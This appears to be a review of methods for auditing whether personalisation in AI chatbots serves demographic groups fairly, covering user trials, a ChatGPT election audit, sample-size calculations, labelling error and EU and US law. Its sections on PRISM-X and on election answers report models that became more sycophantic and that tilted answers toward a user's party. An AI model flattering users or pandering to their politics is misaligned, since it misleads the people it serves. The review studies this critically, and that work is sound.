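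With more cues, testers also have more chances to find a difference by accident, or to report only the cue that makes a model look fair. Abeliuk and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several features of the answers and choosing these measures before seeing the results.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their main test in advance, then had five models judge job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. To check that the test could detect bias, they added artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The test measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. The order in which candidates were presented also affected their rankings at least as much as any demographic difference the researchers measured, so a test should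 vary the format of the question as well as the cue.

Some of these recommendations conflict. Keeping the request identical isolates the effect of the cue, but people from different backgrounds word the same request differently, and a dialect cue consists of the wording itself. Matching real conversations by topic would be more realistic but would leave more possible explanations for any difference. Abeliuk and colleagues ask testers to state whether they prioritized isolating the cue or realism.

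## Trials and audits with real users

Most tests of personalisation use invented users. To find out whether personalisation serves people better, researchers have to let a model adapt to real users and ask what they think, or collect the answers that people's own accounts receive. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with specially trained models and the other with ChatGPT.

### Four models, judged blind

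Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back the participants in the original PRISM study, whose ratings and profiles they already had. In September 2025, nearly two years after the first round, 530 of the 1,500 returned. They came from 52 countries, and each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it;
- a pooled model, which is the generic one after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences together;
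- an individually trained model, which learned from the same preferences by the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues and adds ten learned artificial "words" for each user;
- a prompted model, which read a text about the user. For some participants this text gave only demographic details such as age, gender and employment, and for others it added a summary of their preferences that GPT-4o had written. Some participants got a larger version, Llama 70B.

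Participants held four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw replies from all four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to every model for at least two minutes in total, ranked and rated the conversations, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

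| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the generic model | Weekly price, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually trained | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on preferences clearly helped, even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. But the pooled model achieved about three quarters of the individually trained model's gain in ratings, and participants ranked the individually trained model above the pooled one only about 51% of the time.

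Even the individually trained model's small lead in ratings depends on how one handles technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply, and the pooled model failed most often. The individually trained model leads by 1.5 points after a statistical adjustment for these errors, by 0.7 if one drops every trial that contained an error, and by 0.4 if one drops every participant who saw an error. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

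### Why adapting to the individual added so little

One explanation is that most people want similar things from an assistant. Another is that the pooled model was already somewhat personalized because it had learned from these same participants. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who return to the same topics in the same style may get suitable answers without being identified. If so, individual training might help people more if their preferences were not in the pool, although the system would first have to collect some feedback from them.

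Kirk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to training on diverse feedback. Their experiment doesn't show that the diversity mattered, because they didn't train a model on an equally large but less diverse pool of feedback. Any extra training on people's ratings of conversations might have produced much of the gain.

The average lead of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gained slightly, or that one person in ten gained 15 points and the rest gained nothing. The second possibility would matter a great deal for preference minorities, such as the one user with unusual tastes in Dong and colleagues' simulations.

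The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence against the memory features in commercial assistants. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones, and people liked longer replies. After adjustment for length, people chose the prompted model and ranked it first about as often as the generic one, though they still rated it 2 points lower. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that they used small models and did not optimise the prompts.

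Surprisingly, participants rated the prompted version of the larger model 6 points lower than the prompted version of the smaller one. In the statistical analysis, adding the preference summary to the demographic details changed ratings by less than one point, but a footnote gives average ratings of 59 with the summary and 52 without it. It is therefore unclear whether a model does better when it is given a summary of someone's preferences as well as their age, gender and job.

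### Longer answers and more flattery

Length also explains part of the trained models' success. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. Adjusting for length shrinks the pooled model's lead over the generic model to 2.5 rating points and the individually trained model's lead to 3.3. With that adjustment, the two trained models are equally likely to be ranked first.

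Kirk and colleagues point out that the individually trained model still beats the generic one after this adjustment, and see this as a sign that individual adaptation helps. The pooled model is the better comparison, because it had the same extra training without the adaptation. Against it, the individually trained model keeps its full advantage only in the opening choice after the adjustment.

Training also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily, gave unearned praise and avoided disagreement. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10, and the trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers.

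People gave higher ratings for all three. Among answers of equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each additional point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. If these associations are causal, the increase in specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points and the increase in sycophancy by about 1.1. The trained models therefore probably became both more useful and more flattering.

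This makes it harder to measure each group's gains from users' ratings, because personalisation could appear to help a group most when the model has mainly learned to agree with its members. In the trained models' conversations, when either the user or the model became more sycophantic, the other tended to follow in the next message. Conversations of a few minutes can't show how this affects people over months of use.

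### Who returned, and what is missing about groups

Kirk and colleagues describe the returning participants as similar to the original sample. That is true of large groups, such as women or White people, but some smaller groups shrank much more than others.

| Group | In PRISM | Returned | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |
| Aged 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
| Aged 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
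| Born in Africa | 118 | 49 | 42% |
| Born in Asia | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| Muslim | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| Did not finish secondary school | 43 | 5 | 12% |

Some of this may be chance, since the smallest groups had few members to begin with. But the trial lost most of the people without a secondary education, and PRISM had recruited few of them. People who had given up on chatbots also had less reason to return. Only 2% of the participants who returned had never used a language model, down from 19% of the same people in 2023, and nearly a third now used one every day.

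Kirk and colleagues do not report how the four models compared within any demographic group, so their results don't show whether individual training helped women as much as men, or religious people as much as secular ones. They have released the data, so other researchers could make these comparisons, but with only eight Muslims and five non-binary people, many would reveal very little.

The researchers did try to measure stereotyping, using GPT-5.4 to judge from each participant's profile whether the model's replies relied on stereotypes about that person. Almost every conversation got the lowest possible score, so they dropped the measure. Blatant stereotyping was apparently rare, but judging each user's conversation separately would miss patterns that appear only when answers to different groups are compared, such as slightly lower salary recommendations for one group.

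### What people want a system to use

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an assistant for usefulness, comfort and how much control they would keep. These are the average scores out of 100:

| What the assistant would use | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
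| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, tracked by camera | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active and the others passive, and report that people prefer active methods by 22 points. Much of this gap comes from the last two methods, which few people would expect from a chatbot. If the passive methods include only chat history and demographic details, the gap is about 12 points, so people still clearly prefer saying what they want to having the system work it out.

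People objected to chat history mainly because they felt they had less control over it. They rated it 15 points below written instructions for control, but only 6 points below for usefulness. Commercial assistants rely heavily on past conversations, which people find useful but don't feel fully in control of.

Written instructions also seem to stay accurate over time. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. An assistant that asked people once might not need to ask again for some time. However, this would most help people who can put their wishes into words, and the trial lost most of the people with the least schooling.

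### Simulated users get the average right and the person wrong

Many experiments on personalisation replace people with language models, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues tested this substitution by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details, self-description and stated wishes. It ranked the four models after reading the participant's actual conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

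| Source of the prediction | How often it named the participant's top-ranked model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% |

The last row is a realistic upper limit, because people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations did not always agree. GPT-4o scored far below it. Yet after holding its own conversations, GPT-4o on average ranked the four models in the same order as real people did. Simulated users might therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know which model is more popular, but finding out whom a model fails requires accuracy about individuals, which the simulation lacked.

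GPT-4o's choices also depended heavily on the order of the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although the order was random. Real people only slightly preferred the last position.

The simulated users also talked differently from real ones. They favoured well-worn policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. Simulated users resembled one another far more than real users did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They also repeated details from their profiles much more often, scoring an average of 3.6 out of 10 on this measure, compared with 1.4 for real people.

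Simulated users who keep mentioning their background give a model stronger identity cues than real users would, so a fairness test may exaggerate how differently the model treats groups. Because simulated users resemble one another, the test could also hide differences between groups. Kirk and colleagues note that their simulation was fairly simple and that newer methods may do better.

### The same election questions in 160 accounts

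Outside researchers can't see what commercial assistants tell their users unless the users help. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive US Senate races and had them install a browser extension that asked ChatGPT questions through their accounts. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives the first results of this audit, which ran during the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections.

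Political scientists chose the questions. Some were factual or analytical, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", and others were about whom to vote for. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

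Repeating the questions was essential because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. If two answers without memory differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, memory accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference. A researcher who asked only once in each setting would see a difference of 0.6 and might attribute all of it to memory.

Memory might make answers more erratic without pushing them in any direction, which would also increase their distance from answers without memory. The second answer with memory on helps to rule this out, because two answers with memory would then differ from each other more than two answers without it.

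In the audit, two answers differed more in slant when one used memory than when neither did. The increase was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. CITP describes this as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but the measure captures only how far apart the answers are, so it would also rise if memory made some answers more neutral.

The direction of the change is more informative. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or about 0.08 points. The average would be the same if one answer in twelve moved by a full point. The evidence for this shift is weaker (p < 0.05) than for the difference in distance (p < 0.001).

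The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP also found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and suggests that the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. Users would struggle to notice this because they rarely see the answers other people would get.

These results are preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change. It plans a fuller report with further experiments. The description of the findings has already changed. Eight days earlier, Tameez (2026) reported in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a notice on the journalism site Nieman Lab, that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, including their citation of government websites.

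### What the shift towards a user's party means for groups

Party is not a demographic group, so the audit doesn't show that ChatGPT treats people differently by age, gender or ethnicity. CITP did collect participants' demographic details, and researchers could use the same design to compare groups if enough people took part.

The finding is still relevant because it shows that memory can change answers in real accounts without the user requesting it. Whether the change is appropriate depends on the question. Someone who asks for voting advice might reasonably want an answer that reflects their values, but the effect of tariffs on the country is the same no matter who asks.

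CITP never gave ChatGPT the participants' answers about their politics. ChatGPT may have inferred their party from earlier conversations, or it may have responded to topics that Democrats and Republicans discuss at different rates. The second effect would resemble the one seen in salary recommendations, which varied with the topic of earlier conversations.

The average may also combine people whose accounts held very different amounts of information. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined the histories of more than 1,200 ChatGPT users and found that only 766 had any saved memories. ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations, so users without saved memories may still get personalised answers. But the shift could be close to zero for people who seldom use ChatGPT and much larger for those who share personal details with it daily.

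*AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to simulate partisan users, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. It reports consistent evidence that the chatbots catered to that ideology. The Princeton study also found political adaptation, and it is the better guide to how large the effect is in ordinary use, because simulated users tend to display their assigned identity more strongly than real people do.

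### Tests through programming interfaces

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to a model. The chatbot that people use adds the company's own instructions, tools and memory, so the same test can give a different result in the chatbot.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine standard tests to each chatbot and to the closest matching API model. They used new accounts, switched off memory, and opened a fresh chat for every question.

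Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots. Repeated attempts at the same question also agreed 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the performance gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' instructions and changing the API's settings, but this did not reliably close the gap.

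Companies do not disclose exactly which model a chatbot uses, so some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models. This uncertainty also makes it harder to apply API results to the chatbot.

A loss of 3.4 points need not be unfair, since it might affect everyone equally. But many of the gaps between groups in API tests are no larger than this. The company's added instructions could widen such a gap, close it or leave it unchanged, and an API test can't show which.

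*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) showed that, because of personalisation, the same prompt can get a different response in a real person's ChatGPT or Gemini session than from a model with no user history.

CITP notes that even with memory switched off, a chatbot can often see the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. It cites Chang and Chen (2026) as evidence that personalisation affects answers even when the chatbot does not mention it. If so, the Princeton comparison measures only what memory adds, because any effect of a participant's name would be present in all four answers and would cancel out.

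### When groups ask differently

A chatbot that gives the same answer to the same request can still answer two groups differently if their requests differ. A survey by Bassignana and colleagues (2025), cited by Abeliuk and colleagues, found that people of different socioeconomic status write to language models in systematically different ways.

Suppose an assistant gives a good answer to 90% of detailed requests and 70% of vague ones, whoever sends them. If 60% of richer users' requests and 40% of poorer users' requests are detailed, richer users get good answers 82% of the time and poorer users 78%. A counterfactual test would miss this 4-point gap because it keeps the request the same and changes only who sends it. The gap would appear only in a study of the requests people actually send.

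The developer could narrow this gap without knowing or guessing anyone's income, for instance by having the assistant ask a question when a request is vague.

Groups may also use different versions of a product. Wang and colleagues used one type of subscription per company, because a company may send different accounts to different models. If a company gives paying customers a better model, people who can't afford the subscription will get worse answers, and changing the preference data would not fix that.

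### What real users cost in control

Studies with real users are more realistic, but researchers lose control over who takes part. Someone who lets a browser extension send questions through their ChatGPT account is probably less worried about privacy than most people. People who worry more may also tell ChatGPT less, which would leave it with less information to use for personalisation. If these people are more common in some groups than in others, results from volunteers will misrepresent how memory affects those groups.

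Protecting participants' privacy can also remove evidence of personalisation. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and a program then removed sensitive information. This was reasonable, since the answers might mention someone's health or employer. But personalisation is most visible in passages that draw on personal facts, so the audit may have missed some of the strongest effects.

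In PRISM-X, participants chose their own questions, and all four models answered each participant's opening message. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a comparison between groups would be harder to interpret. If older participants gave lower ratings, the models might have served them worse, or older people might have asked harder questions or used the scale more strictly.

The Princeton audit held the questions constant but could not control what people had previously told ChatGPT. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of studies with real users. A man's account and a woman's account differ both in the gender the system sees and in how the two people have used it. If they get different answers, the researcher can't tell which difference is responsible.

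Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem on the social network X by using 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. Agents with the same assigned personality followed the same instructions for choosing what to like and whom to follow, but some of their accounts displayed a different age, gender or location. These details made little difference on average to what the accounts saw, but the average hid effects for particular personalities. Those effects varied in direction, and about twice as many were statistically significant as would be expected by chance.

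The study tested X's feed rather than a chatbot, and its AI agents may not behave like the people they represent. Morosini and colleagues argue that any such bias cancels out when they compare accounts with the same personality. That protects the estimate of how X responds to a displayed age or gender, but the effects depended on how the agents behaved, so real users could experience different ones.

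## Group labels, small groups and sample sizes

PRISM-X had eight Muslim participants and the Princeton audit had 160 participants in total, so neither could have measured a moderate difference in how an assistant treats a small group. A standard calculation shows that few datasets could.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of one group and 75% of another. By convention, an auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then

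n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the satisfaction rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. In this example, n is about 1,090. Halving the gap roughly quadruples n, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

The problem is worse when a group is rare, since a random sample contains few of its members. The table gives the sample sizes for a group that makes up 2% of users.

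| Satisfaction rates | People per group, if the groups are equal in size | Random sample, to compare two groups of 2% each | Random sample, to compare a group of 2% with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 3,900 | 2,400 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 14,500 | 8,400 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 55,000 | 30,000 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 325,000 | 172,000 |

Comparing the group with everyone else takes fewer people because the larger group's rate has almost no chance error. But in a dataset of 1,500 people, a 2% group has only about 30 members, roughly the number of Muslims in the original PRISM study. At that size, the smallest gap that can be detected reliably is 20 to 25 points, depending on the test.

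Comparing how much each group gains from personalisation is harder still. Suppose personalisation raises satisfaction from 75% to 80% in one group and leaves it at 80% in the other. If different people try each version, the auditor needs about 2,100 people in each of four cells (two groups, with and without personalisation), or 8,400 in all, to detect this difference. The auditor needs fewer people if everyone tries both versions, because each person then serves as their own baseline. If a person's two verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,050 people per group are enough.

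Asking each person more questions is cheaper than recruiting, but it soon stops helping. Answers from one person resemble each other, so n people who each rate m answers provide only as much information as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ratings, where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With ρ at 0.2, thirty people who rate ten answers each are worth 107 independent ratings. If they rate a hundred each, they are worth 144, and they can never be worth more than 150. Kirk and colleagues allowed for this when they analysed which topics people raised in PRISM, by grouping each participant's conversations when calculating the uncertainty. An analysis that treated PRISM's 68,371 rated answers as independent would make its results look far more certain than 1,500 people can justify.

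### Why combined groups shrink fastest

If 20% of users are over 60, half are women and 20% live in the countryside, and these attributes are unrelated, only 2% of users are rural women over 60. A dataset of 1,500 people would include at least 300 with each attribute, but only 30 with all three. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combined groups and, on average, halves their size.

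Results for small groups can change direction by chance. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) added sex, race and immigration status to a model trained on a standard income dataset. For the smallest group formed by combining these attributes, a subset of non-white women, this lowered the error rate by 1.1 percentage points in the training data (265 members) and raised it by 1.2 points in the data held out for auditing (248 members), a difference of about three people in each case.

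Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that small group sizes limit any test of whether personalisation helps every group. Nineteen yes-or-no attributes combine to form 524,288 groups. Even a dataset of all 8 billion or so people in the world would average only about 15,000 people per group, which they show is too few to verify that every group benefits. Many of these groups will appear to do worse by chance, which makes it hard to tell whether any group really does.

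Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extend the result and give a formula for the minimum group size. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, each group needs at least

m = ln(4 × 2^k × (1 − 2v)² + 1) / ln(1 + ε²)

people. Here k is the number of yes-or-no attributes and ε is the smallest gain that every group should receive. The tolerated error, v, is the average of two risks: concluding that every group gains when one does not, and failing to conclude it when they all do. Guessing gives an error of 50%. The table applies the formula to a gain of 5 points and a tolerated error of 25%.

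| Attributes | Combined groups | Minimum people per group | Minimum people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 880 |
| 3 | 8 | 880 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,400 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,780 | 2.8 million |

These are minimums for the hardest cases, so a dataset that meets them may still be too small. Most auditors would also want an error well below 25%.

In one example, Cornelis and colleagues added age and race to a model that predicts whether a hospital stay will exceed three days. The error rate fell by 0.26 percentage points across all 13,337 patients, but rose by 2.2 points among the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45, a net increase of 15 errors in that group. The researchers wanted to verify a gain of at least 0.2 points in every group, but calculated that any test of this would have an error above 40%. They conclude that a hospital would probably keep the generic model.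 That is a sensible default when personalisation requires sensitive information, though a large loss in one group can be easier to establish than a tiny gain in every group.

*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) offers a way to check, from past data, whether personalised choices would do better on average than giving everyone the single best option. It notes that learning what is best for each subgroup generally takes much more data than learning what is best overall. A developer could therefore have good evidence that personalisation works on average but almost none about whether it works for a small group such as older rural women.

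### Partial pooling

Statisticians can get more out of small groups by making assumptions about how groups resemble each other. In partial pooling, the estimate for a group is a compromise between its own average and a prediction based on other people:

estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × prediction

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the typical chance error in the group's average and τ is how far groups typically differ from their predictions. For older rural women, the prediction might come from the results for older people, rural people and women.

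Suppose 60% of a sample of 30 older rural women are satisfied, but the predicted figure is 80%. Chance error is then about 7 points. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, the weight on the group's own result, w, is 0.32 and the estimate is 74%. With 1,000 women and the same 60% result, w would be 0.94 and the estimate 61%. If the 5-point assumption is right, partial pooling reduces the typical error for the group of 30 from about 7 points to about 4.

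Partial pooling assumes that this group is no more unusual than the others. If the assistant satisfies only 60% of older rural women, perhaps because it misreads their dialect, partial pooling hides about two thirds of the gap. The method therefore works worst for the exceptional group that auditors most need to find, much as borrowing from similar users fails people with rare tastes. An auditor should publish the group's own average next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from other people.

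### Ninety comparisons, four or five false alarms

An audit that compares ten groups on nine subjects makes 90 comparisons. If the assistant treats all groups equally, each comparison still has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap at the 5% level, so the auditor should expect 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false alarms. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99%.

The number of significant differences expected by chance is a useful check on published results. Fang and colleagues compared advantaged and disadvantaged users in 15 models at the 5% level. They found seven significant differences, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so most of the seven are probably real. The evidence is much weaker in a study that reports five significant gaps out of 90, because chance alone would produce 4.5 on average at the same level.

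The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 90 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00056. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting a gap between 75% and 80% takes about 2,560 people per group instead of 1,090. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported. It suits a first search for problems, provided the auditor repeats the test on new data before accusing anyone of unfairness.

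Strict correction for multiple comparisons is most likely to miss real gaps in small groups, because their data rarely produce a p-value low enough to pass. An auditor can miss fewer of these gaps by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All of these calculations assume that the auditor knows each person's group, but providers often don't have this information. By default, Claude leaves race and religion out of memory. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents Anthropic from using those memories to check whether most Muslim users get worse answers.

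Guessing the missing labels makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are equal in size and a provider assigns 15% of people to the wrong one at random. Each labelled group then contains 15% of people from the other. If the true satisfaction rates are 80% and 75%, the measured rates are 79.25% and 75.75%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. In general,

measured gap = (1 − 2 × error rate) × true gap

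An error rate of 15% therefore shrinks the measured gap to 70% of the true gap. Detecting it takes about 2,230 people per group, twice as many as with correct labels. If the provider knows the error rate, it can divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true gap. This also magnifies the chance error, so it doesn't restore the lost precision.

The effect is much stronger for small groups. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users belong to a minority, and a method for guessing group membership correctly classifies 85% of the minority and 95% of everyone else. It would label 170 minority members and 490 other people as the minority, so only 26% of the people with that label would belong to the group. A true gap of 20 points between the groups would be measured as about 5 points.

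Labelling errors that aren't random can create apparent gaps as well as hide real ones. Suppose a provider's guesses about gender, like those of the model that Zaman and Garimella tested, tend to label people who discuss technical subjects as male. If the assistant answered technical questions better than other questions, it would appear to favour men in an audit that used these labels, even if it answered men and women equally well on every subject.

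### Asking, guessing or recruiting a panel

Asking users is the most accurate way to obtain labels. In PRISM, participants could choose "Prefer not to say" for any demographic question, and they described their ethnicity and religion in their own words because no fixed list fits every culture. The researchers then had to sort these descriptions into broader categories by hand, so even self-reported labels involve some judgement by others. People who decline to answer may be the ones who most fear unfair treatment. Collecting labels also creates a privacy risk, because a database that links accounts to ethnicity or religion could leak, or the company could later use it for personalisation.

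Guessing users' demographic groups covers everyone, including people who would have refused to state theirs. This is convenient for the auditor but arguably the most intrusive way to label people, since users may never learn that the company has assigned them a religion or an ethnicity, and they can't correct a wrong guess.

With a voluntary panel, a limited number of people agree to share their details and test the assistant. Most users give up no privacy, and the auditor can recruit extra members of small groups instead of relying on a random sample to include them. However, the volunteers give up more privacy, especially if they also share their conversations, and they may not be typical of their groups. For many audits, a large panel with extra recruitment from small groups seems the best compromise. If a company guesses the group labels of other users, it could also guess those of panel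 members and compare the guesses with the labels they report, to measure how often it is wrong.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. According to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender and income are not on the list, so a company can compare men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, and probably also to guess someone's ethnicity.

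Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained an exception for finding and correcting bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this exception, which covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so it did not help providers of ordinary chatbots.

That changed in summer 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority) of other AI systems and models may now also process special categories of data "exceptionally", if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Worse medical advice for one ethnic group might well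 qualify, but a slightly less friendly tone probably would not.

The company must also meet several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- it restricts reuse and access, and protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- no other party receives or gains access to the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
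- it records why it needed the data.

The first condition matters for chatbots because tests with invented users rely on synthetic data, and a company would have to explain why such tests are insufficient. It could say, for instance, that they can't show whether real members of a group ask questions the assistant handles badly. Under the ban on access by others, a company relying on Article 4a can't simply hand users' ethnicity data to an independent auditor. An outside researcher would need a separate legal basis, such as consent from a panel.

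Article 4a permits these checks for ordinary chatbots but expressly does not require them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the article supplements the GDPR and that data protection law continues to apply. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that the data processing involved remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported.

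Further changes to the GDPR are still only proposals. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, but this would concern training more than audits.

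### What has changed in the United States

US civil rights law mainly covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It prohibits intentional discrimination. In some areas, it also prohibits unjustified practices that appear neutral but have a "disparate impact", meaning they harm one group more than others. Showing a disparate impact usually requires comparing results by group, which requires group labels.

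In April 2024, the Justice Department and other federal agencies affirmed in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applies to automated systems, and named unrepresentative data as one source of discrimination. A year later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement based on disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls this an attack on a foundational protection and points out that the Civil Rights Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers.

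The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, also argues that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It recommends that organisations collect data as one way to check that their practices are fair. Companies therefore face less pressure from federal agencies to compare groups, but states and private litigants can still bring cases.

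State laws written specifically for AI are less secure. Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" and then repealed it. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the Colorado law despite the repeal.

It is unclear how far any of these laws cover advice to a chatbot's own user. A chatbot that suggests a lower salary to a woman may cause her to earn less, but unlike an employer that uses a model to reject applicants, it is not making an employment decision.

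### A null result in a small sample

With 30 members of a group in a dataset of 1,500, an auditor would detect a true gap of 5 points only about one time in ten. The other nine times, the audit would find "no significant difference", which a company could quote as evidence of equal treatment. An audit that did detect the gap would overstate it, because the measured gap in such a small group has to reach about 16 points, three times its true size, to be significant.

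A confidence interval shows the uncertainty as a range of gaps compatible with the data. In the table, 77% of a small group and 80% of 20,000 other users are satisfied. The auditor decided in advance to tolerate a gap under 5 percentage points.

| Members of the group | 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points lower to 12 points higher | Too little data to tell |
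| 500 | 6.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher | Too little data to tell |
| 5,000 | 4.3 to 1.7 points lower | A real gap, but within the tolerated range |

The first two results are not statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups are treated equally. To support a claim of near equality, the whole interval has to lie within the tolerated range. With the usual test, which uses a 90% interval, showing that a gap is smaller than 5 points requires about 1,100 people per group if both true rates are 80%. Detecting a 5-point gap requires about as many. Choosing 5 points as the limit is a judgement about fairness, and members of the group might reasonably want a stricter one.

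For each group, an audit should report the number of people and answers, the measured gap with its uncertainty interval, and the smallest gap it could reliably have detected. It should also state how many comparisons the auditor made, where the group labels came from, how often they are likely to be wrong, and how many people declined to give one. If a group is too small to support a conclusion, the auditor should report that instead of dropping the group from the results. Doing so is accurate and shows where to recruit more people.
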